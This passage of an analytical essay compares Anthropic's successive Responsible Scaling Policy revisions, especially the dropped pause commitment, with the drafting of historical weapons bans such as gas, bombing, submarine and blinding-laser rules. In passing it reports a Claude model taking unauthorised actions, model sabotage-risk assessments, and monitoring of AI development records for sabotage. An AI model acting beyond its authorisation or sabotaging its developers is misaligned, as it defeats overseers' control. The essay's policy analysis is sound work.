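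A promise to pause works only if tests can show when a model has crossed a threshold, somebody knows how to build the next safeguards, and the pause ends before competitors make it pointless. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards, such as making a model robust against misuse by a state, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the dangers would be plain to everyone and governments would help to coordinate.

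### The levels left blank

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it thought nobody could specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It expected to fill in the details as it learned more. This is a reasonable way to draft under uncertainty, but it made the commitment most specific at the levels where it was easiest to keep.

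Anthropic originally committed to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the reason was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in groups that match numbered levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. About two months later it activated ASL-3 safeguards, so it reached the third level no longer obliged to have tests ready for the fourth.

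### What changed by 2026

The third level turned out to be achievable. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it did this alone and that the burden on its operations was reasonable.

However, Anthropic had just narrowed the standard. The policy had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that at this level of model capability the main danger was many people getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. The argument is plausible, but the success of ASL-3 still partly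 reflects a lighter requirement.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the old design no longer worked for the higher levels. Its tests for dangerous ability often gave inconclusive results, which made a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for the higher levels might be "outright impossible" without collective action.

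Anthropic's example for the last point comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights, based on the attackers each level should defeat. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and SL5 their top-priority operations. According to RAND, SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

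This is good evidence that a private company could not meet a duty to reach SL5 today. It is weaker evidence about the RSP, because Anthropic had never finished writing down what its highest levels required. In version 3.0, Anthropic did say that the whole industry should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate AI research, the most demanding threshold in the policy. SL4 is one level below SL5, which RAND calls impossible. SL4 may also be out of reach for a single company, but RAND's remark about SL5 doesn't show that it is.

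Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The company deserves some credit for choosing the more visible retreat, since few readers would have noticed a lenient definition of a level that had not been defined before.

### The exception for reckless rivals

The policy had never been quite unconditional. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. Before doing so, Anthropic had to consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

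Version 2, in October 2024, had a much wider escape clause than the first, which had required something close to a war. Anthropic could now lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to a danger that already existed. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

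So the policy already had a remedy for self-endangering compliance sixteen months before Anthropic dropped the pause. The remedy applied only if a competitor had actually behaved this way, and there is no sign that Anthropic ever invoked it.

### Who would gain from a pause

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, meaning a situation in which any party that acts well alone ends up worse off. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might be less safe than if that developer had carried on.

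Anthropic repeated the argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by a single company would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that is needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Checking would be hard because, in the company's words, "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

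This is the self-endangering pattern, and its logic is sound. But Anthropic presents it as a forecast. Directly after describing the danger, it says the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, and that sentence was still there in July 2026. Unlike a U-boat commander in 1915, who could point to actual Q-ships, Anthropic could point only to a competitor that might one day behave this way.

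### Small breaches, and a reason not to find large ones

Anthropic broke its own policy in small ways. Its log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) lists the lapses it had found by October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one field, the tests could not show the safety margin the policy required, because nobody knew how to predict that margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had endangered anyone.

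The late tests are a clear case of an impractical duty. The policy required full testing every three months, which pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic admitted the lapse, gave the reason, and extended the interval to six months. The new duty served the same purpose as the old one. The safety margin was closer to an impossible duty, and Anthropic replaced it with a more general requirement.

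A large breach was less likely to be discovered because the policy had Anthropic run the tests, judge the results and act on them. Once it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it had to have the matching safeguards ready or stop. When results are unclear, anyone in that position has a reason to decide that the model has not reached the threshold, even if they are acting in good faith.

According to the log, Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of junior AI researchers. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the policy would have required had the model crossed the threshold. Although Anthropic replaced the policy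 two weeks later, the report is evidence against the idea that the company was simply avoiding its duties.

### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. A table lists both for each dangerous ability. For AI that automates AI research, the company plans ambitious security projects and a central record of all critical development work, which AI systems will search for signs of sabotage or theft. The recommendations go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state, or its own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

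Two new documents now do much of what the levels used to do. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals that Anthropic describes as public targets and expressly not as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has missed it. One early goal was to build an internal method that found ways round the filters on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

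Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what the company has done about it. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends about sixty pages on the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. Anthropic may argue in these reports that its models add little to risks that other developers already create. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. Version 2 allowed the same reasoning as an exception, through its escape clause,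 but it is now part of the ordinary procedure.

PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 removed explicit references to pausing. That slightly overstates the change. An appendix keeps some promises to delay that depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. But nothing in the new text requires Anthropic to pause regardless of what others do.

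| Version | Date | Changes that bear on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind; exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards; wider exception for reckless competitors |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | End of the commitment to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider within the scope of ASL-3 security |
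| 3.0 | February 2026 | End of the unconditional commitment; roadmaps and Risk Reports begin |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still pause at its own discretion; clearer threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
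| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another new definition of the threshold for automated research; duty to disclose that redactions exist |

Version 3.4 was still the current text in mid-November 2026 and was already facing its first serious test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording of Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On 2 November the company said it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, and on 10 November it said it had met it. Under the policy, the threshold can be met if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace and AI doing the research is plausibly one of the reasons. Anthropic was relying on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

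Outsiders had reached similar conclusions slightly earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the researchers involved still leaned towards "not yet". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the published evidence that the company had crossed the threshold. Readers have trouble judging for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

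Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place or stop. Under version 3.4, it leads to more reporting, outside review and the planned security work. Anthropic declared a threshold met, based partly on a forecast, after doing so no longer triggered an automatic halt. This fits the suspicion that the old rule discouraged such findings but doesn't prove it, because the models had also improved a great deal since February and a company has legal reasons to be frank with investors.

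### The quarrel over version 3

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had championed such policies before joining, defends the change by arguing that it is better for a company to make a promise it can keep than one it will break. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, partly agree but have reservations. Some early advocates of such policies never saw a long voluntary pause as a core goal. They hoped company policies would become the minimum standard for regulation if governments took AI risk seriously, and suspected these policies might be the best available if governments did not.

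RogerDearnaley also makes an argument from odds in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose that very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if a careful company gets there quickly, and a 60% chance if a less careful one does. If only the careful company stops, the chance falls to 60%, so stopping alone is a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same argument, and probably most of them do trust themselves more. If they all follow it, nobody stops, even if every one of them would prefer that all did.

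Critics reply that other people had relied on the promise. Anthropic's own account partly supports this. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Some presumably had the pause in mind. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the RSP, and that the principles behind such policies helped shape early AI laws. People who took jobs because of the policy, or modelled their own rules on it, cannot take those decisions back.

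Critics also complain that a commitment its author can rewrite is not a commitment. The RSP is voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the listing documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document, and it published each change with reasons. That is a fair answer to a charge of deceit, but it doesn't resolve the complaint, because a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when the company would rather not pause, and this design lets the company change the promise at exactly those times.

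Both sides are partly right, because they are judging different things. Version 3 describes what Anthropic will actually do more accurately than version 2, but it constrains the company less. Whether the trade was justified depends largely on whether Anthropic could have kept the old promise.

### Infeasible, or only unwelcome?

Stopping was always possible, because a developer that cannot build the required safeguards can still decline to train the model. Even if someone had proved that nobody can reach SL5, Anthropic could still have obeyed the RSP, though the pause would have been very long. The plea therefore has to be one of self-endangerment, and it depends on how much a pause would have harmed Anthropic.

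*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July 2026, one of which involved unauthorised actions by a Claude model. OpenAI also paused some of its work that year. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it then had, and it used the delay to improve both. The 2023 policy would have required almost exactly this, except that Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay itself. Anthropic also acted alone, a month after Mowshowitz had interpreted its listing documents as ruling out unilateral pacing.

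The delay has not ruined Anthropic so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were also circulating that weekend. The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One sceptic in the discussion under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between two models, which outsiders can't easily check.

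An open-ended halt would be harder to sustain than a six-week one. If the leading companies are a few months apart, a pause of a year would put Anthropic well behind, and a pause until somebody invents SL5 security might last even longer. According to Mowshowitz, the listing documents show about $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. A company in that position could easily survive a short pause but might not survive a long one. But Anthropic signed those commitments after promising to pause. The law of treaties does not let a party plead an impossibility that its own breach created. A claim by Anthropic that it could not carry out a long pause would deserve some of the same suspicion, although buying computing power broke no rule.

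Anthropic's conduct before the change is mixed evidence. In its favour, it amended the policy openly, before any known breach of the pause commitment, and the 2024 escape clause shows that it was worried about competitors long before the promise became inconvenient. Against it, the condition for using that clause had not been met, and the company dropped the unconditional promise entirely when it could have narrowed it, for example to a duty to pause for three months and then reconsider. The pauses of 2026 suggest that it could have survived such a duty.

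The short pause was therefore feasible, and Anthropic gave up the obligation but kept the practice. The long pause would probably have been self-endangering, but nobody has tested this. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. He argues that stopping is undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, which suggests he thinks the company could stop.

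### How far the submarine comparison goes

A submarine commander who could not take a crew to a place of safety could let the ship go, just as a developer without adequate safeguards can decline to train. How much either gave up by taking that lawful option depended on what rivals were doing, which turned a technical shortfall into a strategic problem. Both sets of drafters also left the hardest term undefined. Root refused to define a merchant ship in 1922 because he thought the meaning was obvious, while Anthropic left ASL-4 blank because the meaning was unknown. Both had warning, since Stimson predicted in 1930 that submarine commanders would give in to temptation, and Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that a single company might be unable to meet the later levels.

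The comparison with U-boats fails on countermeasures. Britain used decoys called Q-ships to trap U-boats, but no competitor is known to have set a trap for Anthropic's pause, and Anthropic's main rivals first responded by copying the policy. The danger also arrives more slowly. A commander who surfaced beside a Q-ship might lose his boat within minutes, whereas a company that pauses falls behind over weeks and can watch its competitors while it decides whether to continue.

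The cases also differ in who could change the text. Germany could not amend the London Protocol alone, so it broke the rule, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to amend its commitment. Anthropic thus avoided both openly breaking the commitment and leaving its standing in doubt. But amending it early also removed the chance to find out whether the company would have obeyed it. If the old commitment had lasted nine more months, the company's finding in November that AI was dramatically speeding up its research would have tested it.

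## Which drafting choices made other rules last

The Hague conference of 1899 adopted declarations against three new weapons: shells that spread poison gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Germany got round the gas declaration in 1915, and the balloon declaration did not stop air raids in the First World War. Armies have mostly obeyed the bullet declaration. The same conference wrote all three in the same summer, so comparing them is a good first step in studying the effect of wording.

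### Three declarations from 1899

Under the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gas. The declaration therefore covered only gas delivered by projectiles that had no other purpose.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand, and the wind carried 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration applied only to projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth consider this technically correct but clearly contrary to the spirit of the ban. They add that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, with no effect. A shell that also scattered shrapnel would arguably have escaped the declaration too, because spreading gas would not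 have been its sole object.

The loophole was probably more an excuse for Germany than a motive. The war had reached a stalemate, nobody yet knew how useful gas would be, and Germany feared that France would use it first. Within months Britain had also released chlorine from canisters, and soon both sides were firing gas shells without pretending to obey the declaration. Dijkhoff (2010), in *War, Law, and Technology*, points out that the general rules of land warfare from the same conference already banned poison and weapons that cause superfluous injury. He thinks adding a specific ban to a general one can do harm, because states at war will treat whatever the specific ban leaves out as permitted.

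The balloon declaration had the opposite fault. It forbade dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which was broad enough to cover aeroplanes four years before one flew. But it had a five-year sunset clause, a term that ends a rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. The 1907 conference renewed the declaration, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. The new term was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so the declaration is technically still in force.

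The American law professor Crootof (2015) suggests that more states might have ratified the declaration without the phrase about new methods. Dijkhoff's account of the debates offers a simpler reason. States gave up bombing from the air while it hardly worked and lost interest in the ban as aircraft improved. Both explanations could be true. The broad phrase kept the text up to date, but it also meant that the parties to the ban gave up more with every advance in aviation.

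The third Hague declaration banned bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". Its examples, as Putney gives them in *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, were bullets whose jackets have incisions or do not cover the whole core. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, wanted to ban every bullet that wounds more cruelly than is necessary to put a soldier out of action. He predicted that designers would study the narrower text and find that it allowed every other design. The Dutch general den Beer Poortugael objected that nobody could say where needless cruelty began, and the conference adopted the narrower text.

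Crozier was only partly right. According to Crootof, people still disagree a good deal about which modern bullets the text covers. But armies rarely use expanding bullets, even though police forces prefer them because they stop people more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. The wording may have helped, because its main test is what the bullet does in the body, and it mentions details of construction only as examples.

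An earlier ban relied on a number and aged worse. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, European powers gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The weight limit was a proxy for the kind of projectile someone might fire at a person. Modern armies routinely violate the declaration's literal terms, because many of their tracer bullets, small grenades and exploding rounds for destroying equipment weigh less than 400 grams. They still avoid bullets meant to explode inside a body. A compute threshold in an AI law is also a proxy and could become outdated in the same way.

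### The limits on bombing cities

In 1907 the Hague powers also forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which they intended to include attacks from the air. The idea of an undefended town came from land warfare, where an army could walk into a place that had no garrison. Aircraft cannot occupy a town, and air defences were so weak that they made little difference. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city was defended, which was true but would have been true of almost any large city.

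Negotiators at The Hague tried a more exact rule in 1923. Their draft banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed bombing only against military targets. If a crew could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, it had to leave the target alone. Near the front line, though, crews could bomb a town if there was a "reasonable presumption" that the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never formally adopted the draft. Bomber crews could hardly have applied it, because factories, ports and railway stations stood in the middle of cities and bombing was inaccurate. The Butt Report, a British review of 1941, found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

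Even so, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities for almost a year. In September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Poland, which could barely retaliate, but Hitler ordered his forces not to provoke an air war with Britain. The limits loosened in steps. Britain at first attacked only ships. After a German raid on Rotterdam in May 1940, it began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, and many of the bombs missed. On 24 August several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz.

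Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), conclude that rules are harder to keep if a state's forces can break them by accident. In 1940 bomber crews had to navigate in the dark to obey the rule, and neither government could easily tell whether the other had made a mistake or decided to escalate. But the accident over London may only have hastened the collapse. Britain had invested heavily in long-range bombers for such attacks, and Hugh Trenchard, a former head of its air force, had argued that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to buildings. Each step since May had also brought the bombs closer to civilians.

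### Why "no gas" held

The same governments kept their gas in storage throughout the war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the wartime use of poison gas and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The ban applied however the gas was delivered and whatever other purpose the weapon had, so the German argument of 1915 would not have worked against it. The phrase about analogous materials was as broad as the balloon declaration's phrase about new methods, but it did not discourage states in the same way, perhaps because they wanted gas less. Many states did reserve the right to use gas in retaliation.

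By 1939 the major powers had large stocks. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none, and there were a few incidents in Poland. Otherwise the armies did not use gas on the battlefield, though Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this restraint with the focal point, a solution that two people who cannot talk to each other will both think of because it stands out. Two enemies who would each prefer a limited war still have to guess where the other will stop. If they guess differently, one side's idea of restraint looks like a violation to the other. "Some gas", Schelling wrote, "raises complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances", whereas "no gas" is simple. Governments could also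 keep gas in central depots, out of reach of junior officers, so nobody was likely to use it by mistake. But the limits on bombing were a matter of degree, and any crew could break them with the bombs it carried.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a "no AI" rule would not give armies a comparable line, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They think limits on particular military uses are more likely to succeed.

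### From a loophole to a purpose-based definition

The Protocol banned only the use of gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned developing, producing and storing chemical weapons, so it needed a definition that would not shut down the chemical industry. Its drafters chose a purpose-based definition, which depends on what people intend a chemical for rather than on its technical features. Under Article II, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons.

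| Case | 1899 declaration | 1993 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine released from canisters at enemy troops | Not covered, because there is no projectile | Banned |
| A shell that spreads both gas and shrapnel | Arguably not covered, because gas is not its sole object | Banned |
| A new poison sprayed as a liquid from an aircraft | Not covered | Banned |
| Chlorine for purifying water | Not covered | Permitted in suitable quantities |

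Chlorine shows the advantage of this approach. It is not on the Convention's lists of chemicals for inspection, because industry uses it so widely, but gassing soldiers with it is as illegal as using a nerve agent. The Convention's detailed annex of chemicals, which Crootof cites as an example of a clear prohibition, helps inspectors, but the ban does not depend on it.

The disadvantage of a rule based on purpose is that outsiders cannot see a purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 exempts agents that have a peaceful justification, but it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a massive secret weapons programme after signing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and it gives them something to measure by requiring the types and quantities of chemicals to fit a permitted purpose. Ten tons of nerve agent, for example, is more than any medical laboratory needs.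 By 2022 the treaty's parties had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared, although Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined.

### A narrow ban with a substitute

In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, whether as their "sole combat function" or as one of several. A second use therefore doesn't make such a laser legal, which avoids the weakness of the 1899 phrase "sole object". The text sets no limit on power or wavelength, so the drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

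The ban on permanently blinding lasers still lets armies use lasers for aiming and against optical equipment, even if someone loses their sight as a side effect. They may also use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, as American forces did at checkpoints in Iraq. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, attributes the ban's success largely to this narrow scope. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they had another way to do the same job.

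She knew of no violations by 2015, and Lamberth and Scharre still considered the ban successful in 2023. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes it as a major exception, because states have seldom banned a weapon before using it. But the ban is easy to obey partly because it forbids so little, so it is not a severe test of drafting. No army had come to rely on blinding lasers, and most of the laser weapons under development at the time seem to have been for disabling sensors.

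### The blockade that moved out to sea

The law of blockade specified a result and left the method open. Under the Declaration of Paris of 1856, a blockade was binding only if it was effective, meaning maintained by "a force sufficient really to prevent access to the coast of the enemy". This stopped governments from declaring a coast closed without sending any ships. In the age of sail, a navy usually met the standard by keeping a squadron just outside the enemy's ports.

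Mines, torpedo boats and submarines made close blockade extremely dangerous. A navy that insisted on it would have lost its ships to a weaker enemy, which is an example of self-endangering compliance. Britain gave it up before the First World War and instead guarded the exits from the North Sea, in the English Channel and between Scotland and Norway. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area.

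The 1856 text required a blockade to be effective but did not require ships to stay close to the shore, so Britain could move its blockade farther out without rejecting the standard. But the distant cordon also controlled traffic to neutral ports, which the unratified Declaration of London of 1909 would have forbidden, and neutral governments protested. Britain justified its widest measures as reprisals against Germany. The San Remo Manual still requires a blockade to be effective and allows the blockading force to stay as far away as military needs require. The rule survived, but neutral shipping lost much of the protection that close blockades had given it.

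### Three lists of what makes a rule succeed

Legal scholars and defence analysts have tried to draw general criteria from cases like these. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) names six features of a weapon that affect whether states will regulate it: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, how far it upsets the social or military order, and how notorious it is with the public.

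Crootof lists eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, is ineffective, or is unnecessary because armies can reach the same objective by other means. The other four are a clear and narrow text, earlier regulation of similar weapons, public pressure, and commitment by enough states. Scharre and Lamberth, who drew on this list and another, group their factors into desirability and feasibility.

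The lists overlap most on usefulness, since all of them expect states to hold on to a weapon that gives them something no other weapon can. They differ in several ways that matter to a drafter:

- Watts's six features all belong to the weapon, so a drafter can do nothing about them. He is also asking mainly whether states will accept a rule, which is different from whether they will obey it. States accepted the submarine rules widely and still broke them.
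- Watts treats disruptiveness as a strong sign that regulation will fail. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the reasons why states want regulation. Both can be right, because the powers that a new weapon threatens may want a ban and be unable to get one.
- Crootof favours narrow bans, while Scharre and Lamberth favour complete ones. The laser ban satisfies both, because it covers very little but allows no exceptions within what it covers. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines does something similar by forbidding their use "under any circumstances" and putting the complications into the definition of a mine.
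- Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator of success. This is close to being circular, since a committed state is more or less one that intends to keep the ban.

Only Scharre and Lamberth list the ability to comply among the factors that make a rule last. By Watts's or Crootof's criteria, the submarine rules failed because submarines were too useful to restrain, and their lack of room for the people they were supposed to rescue hardly matters. Crootof's point about substitutes comes closest to addressing feasibility, because a rule is easier to obey when there is another way to do the job.

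### How much the wording explains

Crootof's appendix covers nine weapons, from crossbows to blinding lasers. She classes four of the bans as failures and discusses the other five as successes of varying degree. Nine cases are too few to show how much each of the eight traits contributed. She warns that her list is not exhaustive and does not weigh the factors. Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon. All three studies work backwards from known outcomes, which makes it easy to find a pattern that would not have predicted them.

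A deeper problem is that a weapon's usefulness influences the wording of the rule. Crootof quotes a 1928 writer who thought that states restrict weapons in roughly inverse proportion to their effectiveness. A state that badly wants to keep a weapon will refuse a total ban and accept a use restriction, which allows the weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others, as France and Japan did with submarines. If the restriction then fails in war, a later reader may conclude that use restrictions are weak, even though the weapon's value explains both the wording and the failure. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked, but the states with the most to lose would probably have refused to sign them.

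Some comparisons avoid part of this problem. Gas and expanding bullets both have real military uses, and the threat of gas alone forces soldiers into masks that spoil their aim and make it hard to breathe, yet both bans have mostly held. Comparing gas with city bombing keeps the governments and the war the same. However, Britain had planned its air strategy around bombing, while armies knew from experience by 1939 that gas would not decide a battle. Scharre and Lamberth think this knowledge was the main reason armies that had used gas in the First World War did not use it in the Second, and that the 1925 treaty only helped.

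Complicated rules can last under some conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set intricate limits and survived from 1972 to 2002. It had only two parties and restricted what they deployed in peacetime, when each could check on the other by satellite and neither had to apply the rules in combat.

The broadest evidence comes from political scientist James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Lamberth and Scharre report his finding that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Crootof notes that he also found better compliance with the bans on chemical and biological weapons than with the other treaties he examined. That result fits the case for simple, total bans, but it fits equally well with the explanation that states comply more readily when the banned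 weapons are less useful to them.

Wording therefore probably cannot save a ban on something a government believes it needs to survive. It matters more when governments are fairly willing to hold back, because a clever reading or an honest mistake may then be enough to end their restraint. The canisters at Ypres and the lost bombers over London are examples, though other pressures were already strong in both cases.

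### Did precision weapons make bombing limits easier to obey?

Bombing from aircraft became far more accurate after 1945, while the basic duty to attack only military targets remained. Crozier anticipated such improvements in 1899, when he argued against a permanent ban on weapons launched from balloons. He thought that if inventors made balloons controllable, using them might shorten wars and reduce their evils.

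A modern guided bomb usually lands within metres of its aiming point, so an air force that has such bombs can hit specific targets that a crew at night in 1940 could not. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, so an air force must do more as its equipment improves. The same addition forbids bombing several separate military targets in a city as if they were one.

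But accurate weapons can still be aimed at the wrong target. In 1999 an American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with guided bombs because planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military building. Dijkhoff argues that when one side can strike precisely from a distance, the weaker side has good reason to hide among civilians, which makes the duty harder to perform again. A government that wants to bomb civilians can also do so more accurately. The richest air forces can now perform the duty more easily, but it is much less clear that they obey it more often, because the wars before and after guided bombs differ in many other ways.

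### The drafting choices compared

Every choice in the table has at least one case against it, and several of the best-known successes depended on more than one choice.

| Drafting choice | Cases in favour | Counterexamples and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban instead of a use restriction | Gas in the Second World War; the limits on bombing and submarines, which allowed some uses and failed | The balloon ban had no exceptions and failed; states mostly accept total bans on weapons they can spare |
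| A simple line that both sides can see | "No gas" | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was complicated and lasted thirty years |
| Purpose-based definition | Chemical Weapons Convention; blinding lasers | The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, and no inspectors could check its purposes |
| Technical definition or number | Expanding bullets, in part | Gas "projectiles" in 1899; the 400-gram limit of 1868 |
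| Narrow scope that leaves a substitute | Blinding lasers | The gas declaration of 1899 was also narrow, and canisters were the substitute |
| Catch-all phrase for new methods | "Analogous" materials in the 1925 Protocol | "Other new methods" in the balloon declaration may have driven states away |
| A required result instead of a method | Effective blockade | Neutral shipping lost protection when the method changed |
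| Sunset clause | It made the balloon ban easy to agree in 1899 | The ban came up for renewal just as aircraft were becoming useful |

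## Choosing what triggers the rule

Most AI laws use training compute as a stand-in for danger, much as the St Petersburg Declaration used a projectile's weight. A drafter could instead measure what a model can do, how many people use it, or how big its developer is, and each choice covers a different group of companies.

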